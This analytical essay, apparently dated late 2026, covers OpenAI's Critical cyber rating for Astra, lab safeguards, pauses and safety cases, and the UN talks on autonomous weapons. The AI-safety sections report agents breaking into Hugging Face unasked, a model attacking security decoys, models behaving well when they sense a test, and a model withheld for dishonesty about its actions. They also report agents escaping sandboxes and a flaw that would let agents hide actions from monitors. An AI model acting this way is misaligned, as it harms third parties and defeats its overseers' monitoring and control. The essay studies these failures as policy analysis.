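The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

In February 2026 OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High for cyber attack. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on tests from the previous few days, the company could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, seven months after the first High model was deployed but only 25 days after the public warning about Astra.

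A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. On that test, Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two unreported flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

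OpenAI ran these tests itself and profits from a reputation for powerful models. But the Critical rating delayed the product and required expensive work, so the company had reasons not to exaggerate. The published examples cover a browser and an operating system, while the definition refers to "many" critical systems. The rating therefore involves some extrapolation, which is reasonable for a rule meant to give a warning.

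### Present danger in cyber attack and in biology

People had used a general-purpose model as a weapon before OpenAI rated any model High for cyber attack. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The account comes from Claude's developer, but it describes an actual campaign, and Anthropic had little to gain from inventing it.

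Thresholds like OpenAI's are meant to prevent severe harm, so lesser harm can start well below them. Attackers may already be using a model that has "not reached Critical."

The evidence on biology is much weaker. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks using either mid-2025 AI models or only the internet. Of the roughly 76 people in each group, four finished with AI (5.2 percent) and five with only the internet (6.6 percent).

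These numbers are too small to rule out a real difference in either direction. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 13 percent. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It doesn't show how much later models would help a novice, or how much any model would help a trained biologist.

Part of the reason for the contrast is that laboratory work is physical. A model can write a cyberattack, run it, detect that it failed and try again within seconds, without human help. In a laboratory, a person has to handle the cells, and written advice doesn't give that person the manual skill to do it.

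OpenAI had nevertheless begun to strengthen its biological safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level. The trial doesn't prove this was a waste, because a company that waits for novices to succeed before adding safeguards would add them too late.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) could attack computer systems. A large group of the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which host AI models. OpenAI hadn't asked them to, and no criminal or spy was involved.

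Astra took no part, and OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High. If the models involved were at that level, the company's policy did not cover the break-in. The policy required safeguards for a High model to be in place by its release, but the harm came from an internal test. OpenAI believes the safeguards it was already using for its customers would have prevented the attack.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought most dangerous, mainly employees' use of its newest models and its most advanced runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

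After the event, OpenAI added decoys to the hardest tasks from the July test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56 percent of tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative than Astra's. GPT-5.6 Sol already existed, so OpenAI could probably have run a similar test before releasing it and learned how often it strays. Having the idea for the test mattered more than having a finished Astra. Astra's clean record is harder to interpret, because OpenAI had learned from the break-in and paid special attention to this behaviour in training. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the European think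 tank CFG, raises this objection to safety testing in general.

A good result may not carry over to the next version either. According to press reports quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks.

### What seven months were enough for

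OpenAI judged that it had made Astra safe enough to release. It had improved its protections with each launch since February. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of "jailbreaks", requests designed to get round a model's training to refuse, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The remaining 8.5 percent still matters, because an attacker can try again. If somebody made ten attempts and each had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is

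$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 0.59$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including software that looks for misuse and stricter limits on suspicious accounts. The calculation shows only why refusals can't be the sole safeguard. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and a company can impose this kind of restriction almost immediately.

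Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards might also stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. OpenAI said it expected more of this friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. With more time, it might have built safeguards that better distinguished defenders from attackers.

Safeguards for development were still inadequate after the seven months. By the time a test shows that a model is Critical, the model exists and employees may be using it, so these safeguards need to be in place before the test. OpenAI had to pause work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, and on 18 August a significant number of projects were still waiting. It needed to isolate its research computers from the internet and from each other, and to extend its monitoring. It estimated that the extra monitoring would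 add roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitored.

In September, after the Critical rating, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some of them escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October. It also said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

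On 22 October, two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported several more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

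Much of the work took only weeks once OpenAI made it a priority, and engineers had likewise developed the nuclear locks quickly after Kennedy stepped in. Seven months may have been long enough for the engineering if OpenAI had treated February's High rating as a warning about its own laboratories as well as its customers. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, blames the culture more than the rules. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* summarises his view that fixing problems once they become apparent will fail with autonomous AI, and that laboratories need layers of backup like those in nuclear power plants.

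### Pausing when safeguards are missing

When *L* exceeds *W*, a threshold needs to be backed by a commitment to pause. In February 2026, the month of OpenAI's first High model, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

Companies paused AI work in 2026 despite the usual objection that rivals carry on when one company pauses alone. After the July break-in, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The September pause lasted 11 days. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

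Anthropic followed in November, when it put off the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks to improve security. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company evidently still thought it could accept a delay, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted it after a dispute over military use.

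These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, but they don't replace the pledge. A company that decides case by case whether to pause can weigh the safeguards against the money it is losing, and its rivals can't count on it to stop. The pauses were also all short, giving engineers time to repair known faults but not to do research that takes years.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now proposes that Congress require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could halt a model that is too dangerous, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to build the next ones. The wait would guarantee that much warning at one important step, whatever the tests had shown. Amodei still calls a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because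 authoritarian states might get ahead.

Others want to stop some systems before anyone builds them. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). CFG argues that governments should define which systems are too risky to develop, because tests miss some abilities and thieves can steal a dangerous model even if its maker never releases it. The theft argument is strong, since a threshold on release doesn't restrict the use of a stolen copy. But a ban must define the systems it covers, which is difficult when the dangerous ability comes from a useful one. A law against models that can find serious flaws in software would also forbid the models that help programmers repair them.

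### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, during its 11-day pause, OpenAI suggested a stricter rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would write structured safety documents before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other industries where failures can kill people have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release.

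This changes who has to prove what. Under a threshold, training goes on until a test reveals a danger. Under OpenAI's proposal, it stops until somebody has made a good argument for continuing. The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the main checks:

- A person outside the team that wrote the safety case writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the training team must answer.
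- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alarm, the run pauses automatically.
- If somebody discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security hole, every affected run has to stop.

Nobody can fully describe a model before its training ends, but the developer can still make an argument about its surroundings, for instance that the computers have no route to the internet and that monitors will catch an attempt to find one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, states that the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training because it can't yet rely on the model to behave well.

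An argument that a model is isolated has to take into account what that model can do, however, and models are getting better at finding ways out. The developers therefore need to repeat their test attacks on the system with each stronger model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists this among the guidelines, along with unalterable records of the agents' actions.

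OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. By November it described them as a process it had introduced. Only the company's own leaders hold vetoes, so the rule depends on their willingness to use them. thezvi, a frequent critic of the laboratories, wasn't sure the plan would be enough but thought it would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the model by employees or customers.

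### Safeguards that take longer than the warning

One argument for thresholds is that they avoid wasted effort. The nearsightedness Ord describes affects AI companies too, and a team that had started on every possible safeguard in 2023 would have guessed wrong about many of them. OpenAI's monitors now read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Companies only began to sell models trained to reason at length in 2024, so an engineer designing a monitor in 2023 would probably have built something else. Early tests would also have given little indication of which danger would become urgent first.

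This works for safeguards that a company controls and can build quickly, such as refusals, limits on access and software that looks for misuse, but it works badly when other people have to act. One of the flaws that OpenAI's agents found in the autumn was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. Brotli's programmers had fixed the fault in their code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they released no corrected version until more than half a year later, after OpenAI told them about it.

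A common threshold for all companies would also take time, because they would have to agree on how to measure a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with safeguards before each increase. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published scores. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

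Encryption takes longer still. Governments and companies have spent years developing standards that should survive attack by future quantum computers, and have only recently begun to implement them. On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of these standards. Otto (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the result poses no danger to present systems. The new attack is far slower than existing ones on keys of the size people use.

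But suppose a later model found an attack that worked. Its developer could withhold the model, but a rival's model might find the same attack a few months later. Banks and governments would need years to replace the codes, so they would have too little time even if every developer obeyed the threshold.

Some preparation doesn't require knowing which code will fail. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that CIRG, a group that assessed the result, recommends combining codes built on different kinds of mathematics. CIRG also wants the American standards agency to approve a wider range of codes, even if some are less efficient. Experts quoted in the article add that engineers should build systems that let them replace a weakened code quickly, which is much easier to arrange before anyone has broken it.

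## 2014 to November 2026: the talks in Geneva and the case for waiting

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) now has 128 member states, which can act only by consensus, whereas an AI company can pause its own work within days. After more than twelve years of talks, the states have no binding rule on autonomous weapons. They have repeatedly postponed a decision, for reasons that have changed over time.

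### From informal meetings to guiding principles

In 2013 CCW members agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts "to discuss the questions" that autonomous weapons raised, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met once a year from 2014 to 2016.

In *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, Sauer (2016) reviewed the talks after the third meeting. He thought only forerunners of autonomous weapons existed, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Fourteen countries had called for a ban, and no government was openly promoting the weapons, although Israel and the United States had said they might bring some benefits. Sauer saw four possible outcomes: a binding ban, narrower restrictions, a voluntary code of conduct, or nothing. Although he warned that the CCW was known as a place "where good ideas go to die a slow death", he wanted a ban while nobody had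 the weapons.

In December 2016 the members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which began work in 2017. That year Russia saw no point in banning weapons that didn't exist, and feared that a ban would also hold back civilian robotics, according to *Rusia nuk i përmbahet ndalimit të robotë vrasës*, an Albanian-language report.

By the summer of 2018, 26 countries supported a complete ban. Campaigners named Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia as the main opponents of formal negotiations, according to Mercado Militar's *Potencias bloquean conversaciones formales sobre los "robots asesinos"*. Russia's foreign ministry now said existing international rules were enough, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. The group meeting in Geneva recommended more talks.

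In 2019 the members adopted eleven guiding principles. These confirmed, for example, that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles were not binding and didn't settle how much control a person must have.

### The 2021 conference and the turn to New York

The CCW holds a review conference every five years. By the December 2021 conference, a majority of its members wanted curbs on the weapons for the first time, according to The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*. The United States and Russia opposed such curbs. Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* says the experts had reportedly made considerable progress towards outlining a measure, but Russia and others stopped them from submitting a report. The conference gave the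 experts just ten more days of meetings, in 2022.

Supporters of new rules then turned to the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Boulanin writes in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security* that the CCW also lost its monopoly on diplomatic talks about military AI that year. In 2025 the Assembly held its first meeting devoted to autonomous weapons. KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags* explains that the agenda included questions the CCW doesn't cover, such as human rights and use by armed groups. The Assembly's resolutions aren't binding, but they show how many governments want a treaty.

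Meanwhile, the CCW gave its experts a three-year mandate, their longest yet. They were to finish by the end of 2026, and preferably a year earlier, according to the Dutch diplomatic mission's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, published by Netherlands and You. They used nearly all of that time. The CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group.

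### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group met for ten days a year and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the result to a preparatory meeting the following week. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records his summary. The report sets out "elements of an instrument", which include:

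- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon;
- confirmation that the laws of war apply, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement for enough human judgement and control to comply with the law;
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on an understanding of how it will behave in different circumstances;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

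The elements aren't binding, and the group deliberately left open whether a future instrument would be. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. France said work was still needed on subjects including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on how far a weapon may change its own mission settings, and technical requirements for tests. These are serious gaps for weapons whose software changes often.

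At the same meeting, states disagreed about what to do next. Austria wanted to start negotiating a protocol, because "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". Panama proposed that the group meet for no more than five days if it was only going to repeat itself. The United States wanted several more years, with more sessions and specialist subgroups. India asked for enough time to keep deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. China said it would accept a mandate everyone could agree on.

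Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, of which 66 were CCW members, just over half the membership. In October, the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, voted on a call to negotiate an instrument, and 163 states voted in favour, by the Red Cross's count.

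### The Seventh Review Conference

The review conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. The United States proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines instead.

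Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported this, but under the consensus rule one objection was enough to block the agenda, and the session adjourned. Russia had used a similar dispute to make the 2024 meeting informal.

It kept formal negotiations blocked all week, so delegates met informally, without observers such as the European Union, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). On the last day the Egyptian delegation shouted at the conference president to protest the exclusion of states that hadn't joined the convention. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's, says diplomats accused Russia of bad faith but thought the Americans wanted a text everyone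 could accept.

Press accounts disagree about where some of the other governments stood. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. Antena 3 adds France and Germany to the opponents, while IBTimes UK lists both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. Article 36, a British campaign group, had earlier reported that France, Germany and 12 other NATO members were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' elements. Stanciuc writes that France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and voluntary parts, and Germany an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. This may explain the contradiction, since a government can be ready to negotiate without insisting that the whole result be binding.

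Negotiators worked through Friday night. The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the states settled on a verb that Yeni Şafak translates as "develop" and other reports give as "elaborate". A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The states announced a deal at about 4:30 on Saturday morning, 21 November.

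Under the new mandate, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument by consensus. It will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, and it reports in 2028. The wording of successive mandates shows how slowly the talks have moved:

| Year of decision | What the experts were to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "discuss the questions" the weapons raise |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus" possible measures |
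| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate by consensus" an instrument |

The experts have moved from discussing possible measures to elements of an instrument and now to a whole instrument, so the 2026 decision went further than the last one. But a state can veto making the instrument legally binding, as well as veto its content. Unless Russia changes its position, the group can produce at most a voluntary text by 2028.

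### How people received the decision

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision to extend the talks a "significant achievement" but also described it as a glass half full or half empty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu said the way to one was "still open", Anews reported. She regretted that the procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing convention.

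The Red Cross said that states had missed an opportunity and asked them to find a way to act on the First Committee's vote. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said states had decided it was enough to talk "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities". A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

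Nakamitsu and the campaigners differed mostly because she compared the result with the collapse that Russia could have caused, while they compared it with the treaty that most governments wanted.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the preparatory meeting that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It agreed that people must control the weapons, but wanted each state to decide how.

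This view has a lot of merit. The laws of war don't depend on a particular technology, and the commander remains responsible even if a program picks the target. A special treaty might even weaken the law if governments concluded that anything it left out was allowed.

The states in Geneva agree that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, and said so in 2019 and again in September 2026. But they haven't agreed on what it requires of someone using one. The United States, which opposes binding rules, said in September that the experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new review. If governments' own lawyers haven't settled this after twelve years, a commander can't be expected to know the answer. Austria warned that each country would adopt its own interpretation. Weapons reviews were supposed to deal with such questions, but few states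 are known to carry them out.

Forces that already attack civilians illegally, as in Sudan, may also ignore a new treaty, which limits what one can be expected to achieve. That is still a poor reason to delay clarifying the law for armies that intend to obey it.

### Are the definitions still unsettled?

A treaty could ban the guns that protect ships from missiles or ban almost nothing, depending on how it defines an autonomous weapon. Treaties are hard to amend, and machine vision has changed enormously since 2014. If negotiators had fixed a definition that year, they might well have regretted it.

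This reason for waiting has the best record, because waiting led to a result. The members had no agreed definition in 2018, but in 2026 they agreed on a description that the American delegate praised as flexible and clear. She said that consensus on it had "long eluded us", partly because the technology was changing so fast.

The same success makes it a much weaker reason for waiting now. Some governments may have accepted the description only because it doesn't bind them, and Italy said it was broad enough to refine during negotiations. Governments could easily quarrel over it again once it has legal consequences, but they would do so whenever negotiations began, even after ten more years of discussion. India is right that the rules must keep up with the technology. A treaty could provide for that with regular reviews, which the CCW already holds.

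Russia's stated reasons suggest that its objection was never mainly about timing. In 2017 it said autonomous weapons didn't exist. In 2026 it told the preparatory meeting that they had big advantages and could reduce harm to civilians. It opposed a ban both times. The American position is easier to take at face value, since the United States named specific legal questions and proposed ways to work on them.

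### Would a treaty bind only the scrupulous?

Anderson and Waxman feared that dishonest states would keep the weapons while honest ones gave them up. Verification is the main difficulty. Sauer, who wanted a ban, conceded that full autonomy may require "merely flipping a software switch", which an inspector could hardly see. In 2016 Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary, said that his country would not let machines decide to kill, but that it might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to do so.

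Recent history supports this fear. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they felt threatened by Russia, which had never joined. They had followed the treaty for years but decided that it was no longer safe to do so.

There has been no treaty on autonomous weapons, so nobody can say which states would have cheated on one. But waiting hasn't protected the states that would have complied, because Russia has spent the time building drones that guide themselves. Delay would help those states if somebody used it to develop ways of checking the weapons, such as tamper-resistant records of who approved each attack. A mandate to discuss legal wording for another two years doesn't guarantee that anyone will do that work.

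Negotiators could also address this danger in the treaty itself, by delaying its entry into force until certain military powers had joined or by letting a member suspend some limits while fighting an enemy outside the treaty. Either provision would make the treaty easier to accept, but would also make it weaker in a war, when civilians would need it most.

### Do defenders need the weapons?

Ukraine is the hardest case for supporters of a ban. It hopes that autonomy will make up for its smaller army, and a rule that took autonomous weapons away from the victim of an invasion would be difficult to defend.

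Yet according to the Guardian, Ukraine was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. Ukraine risked little by taking this position, since Russia was certain to use its veto. Still, it suggests that the Ukrainian government didn't expect the rules under discussion to disarm it.

The Red Cross wants to prohibit only autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Under those rules, Ukraine could keep interceptors that shoot down drones, and drones that follow a target their operator has marked. It would have to give up drones that search for soldiers and kill them without approval.

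The need for defence is therefore a strong argument against the ban on all autonomous weapons that Sauer proposed in 2016, but it applies to only a small part of the Red Cross's plan. That part does conflict with the need for defence, because an army short of soldiers may want this kind of drone to hold a front line, just as Finland wanted mines. States would have to decide whether the danger to civilians, and to soldiers trying to surrender, outweighs the help to the defender. Waiting doesn't make that choice easier, because any army that comes to depend on such drones will find them harder to give up.

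### What the delay has cost

Between 2016 and 2026, more governments came to support rules, while those that didn't invested more in the weapons. Fourteen states wanted a ban in 2016 and 26 in 2018. About 100 supported binding rules in 2026, but not necessarily a complete ban, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Over the same period, the United States began preparing a command for autonomous warfare, and Russia went from saying the weapons didn't exist to praising them. The delay would have helped supporters of rules if the talks used majority voting, but it has hurt them because the talks require consensus, and a treaty therefore needs the agreement of the governments that now have the most to lose from it.

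Armies also come to rely on new weapons, which can make later rules harder to follow. In a 2026 joint statement, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots urged states to act before the weapons "become entrenched in military practice". Software that recommends targets shows how this can happen. Antena 3 reports that Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If a rule required officers to examine each target properly, a headquarters used to that pace would need far more staff or would have to carry out far fewer strikes.

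The spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups would be the hardest consequence of delay to reverse. An article on Robohub argues that armies are developing these weapons assuming they can contain them, even though weapons have historically spread. A treaty could restrict production and sales, but it couldn't recall software that people had already copied. There is little public evidence so far that armed groups have such weapons, so an early treaty might still prevent their spread.

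Not all the harm since 2014 can be blamed on delay. Russia probably wouldn't have joined a treaty adopted in 2021, and the treaty wouldn't have stopped its drone attacks on Kyiv. Delay has more clearly hurt the countries that would have joined, which have spent years buying weapons and training troops without knowing which systems they might later have to scrap.

### Voluntary rules in the meantime

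Governments can adopt voluntary rules faster than a treaty, and the United States is more likely to take part. The American delegation proposed in September that states tell each other how they apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons. India suggested comparing how countries put the agreed elements into practice. Both could begin immediately. A government that has never reviewed a weapon could copy another's procedure, and officials might discover disagreements before their forces met in a war.

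Voluntary measures can be hard to agree on. At separate UN talks on military AI in 2026, participants discussed exchanging information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Arms Control Association (2026) reports that they reached no consensus on either measure or on a binding ban on AI in targeting. The American plan for the CCW would also have given up the speed advantage of voluntary measures, since governments would have spent five years on non-binding guidelines.

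The greater risk is that voluntary rules replace binding ones. A government under pressure to accept a treaty could point to the guidelines and say the problem is under control. The mixed instrument that France and Switzerland are willing to consider would reduce this risk. States could make the prohibitions binding and put technical advice, such as test methods, in a voluntary part that experts update as the weapons change.

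### A treaty without the main military powers

States have gone outside the CCW before, for the landmine treaty of 1997 and the cluster munitions treaty of 2008. The CCW's attempt at rules on cluster munitions failed in 2011. After the 2021 conference, Amnesty International UK saw the same pattern in autonomous weapons, with a powerful minority blocking a majority that wanted a law. Fortune (2021) reported that some people thought the conference's failure might be the best opportunity in years. In 2026, observers and former military officers were still only advising states to be ready to consider a route outside the CCW.

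Many supporters of a treaty are reluctant to move the talks out of the CCW. South Africa told the preparatory meeting that it wanted a clear mandate to negotiate, but warned against moving the talks elsewhere. South Korea and India also feared competing sets of rules. The 163 votes in the First Committee therefore don't mean that 163 states are ready to negotiate without Russia and the United States.

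Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which allows a majority of members to call a conference on a new protocol. A single state could not then block the conference, but it might still be able to block the result, because additional protocols must be adopted in the same way as the convention itself, which states adopted without a vote. The General Assembly could instead adopt a treaty by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the negotiating conference.

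A treaty without the main producers would not cover most of the current weapons. It would also be harder to enforce through public disapproval than the landmine treaty, since a victim's wounds don't show whether a machine chose the target. But it could stop its members from making, buying or passing on the prohibited weapons, which would shrink the market for companies elsewhere. NATO countries that joined would have to decide whether their troops could fight alongside American units that used such weapons. The United States would have to account for their decisions when planning joint operations, even if it never signed.

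The possibility of a separate treaty may also influence the talks in Geneva. Russia, which has a veto there, told the preparatory meeting that discussing the weapons in any other forum would be counterproductive. If supporters of a treaty draft a text and find a host before 2028, Russia and the United States will have to choose between helping to write the rules and letting others write them. The threat will have little effect if those supporters again soften their demands on the last night because they have no other forum.
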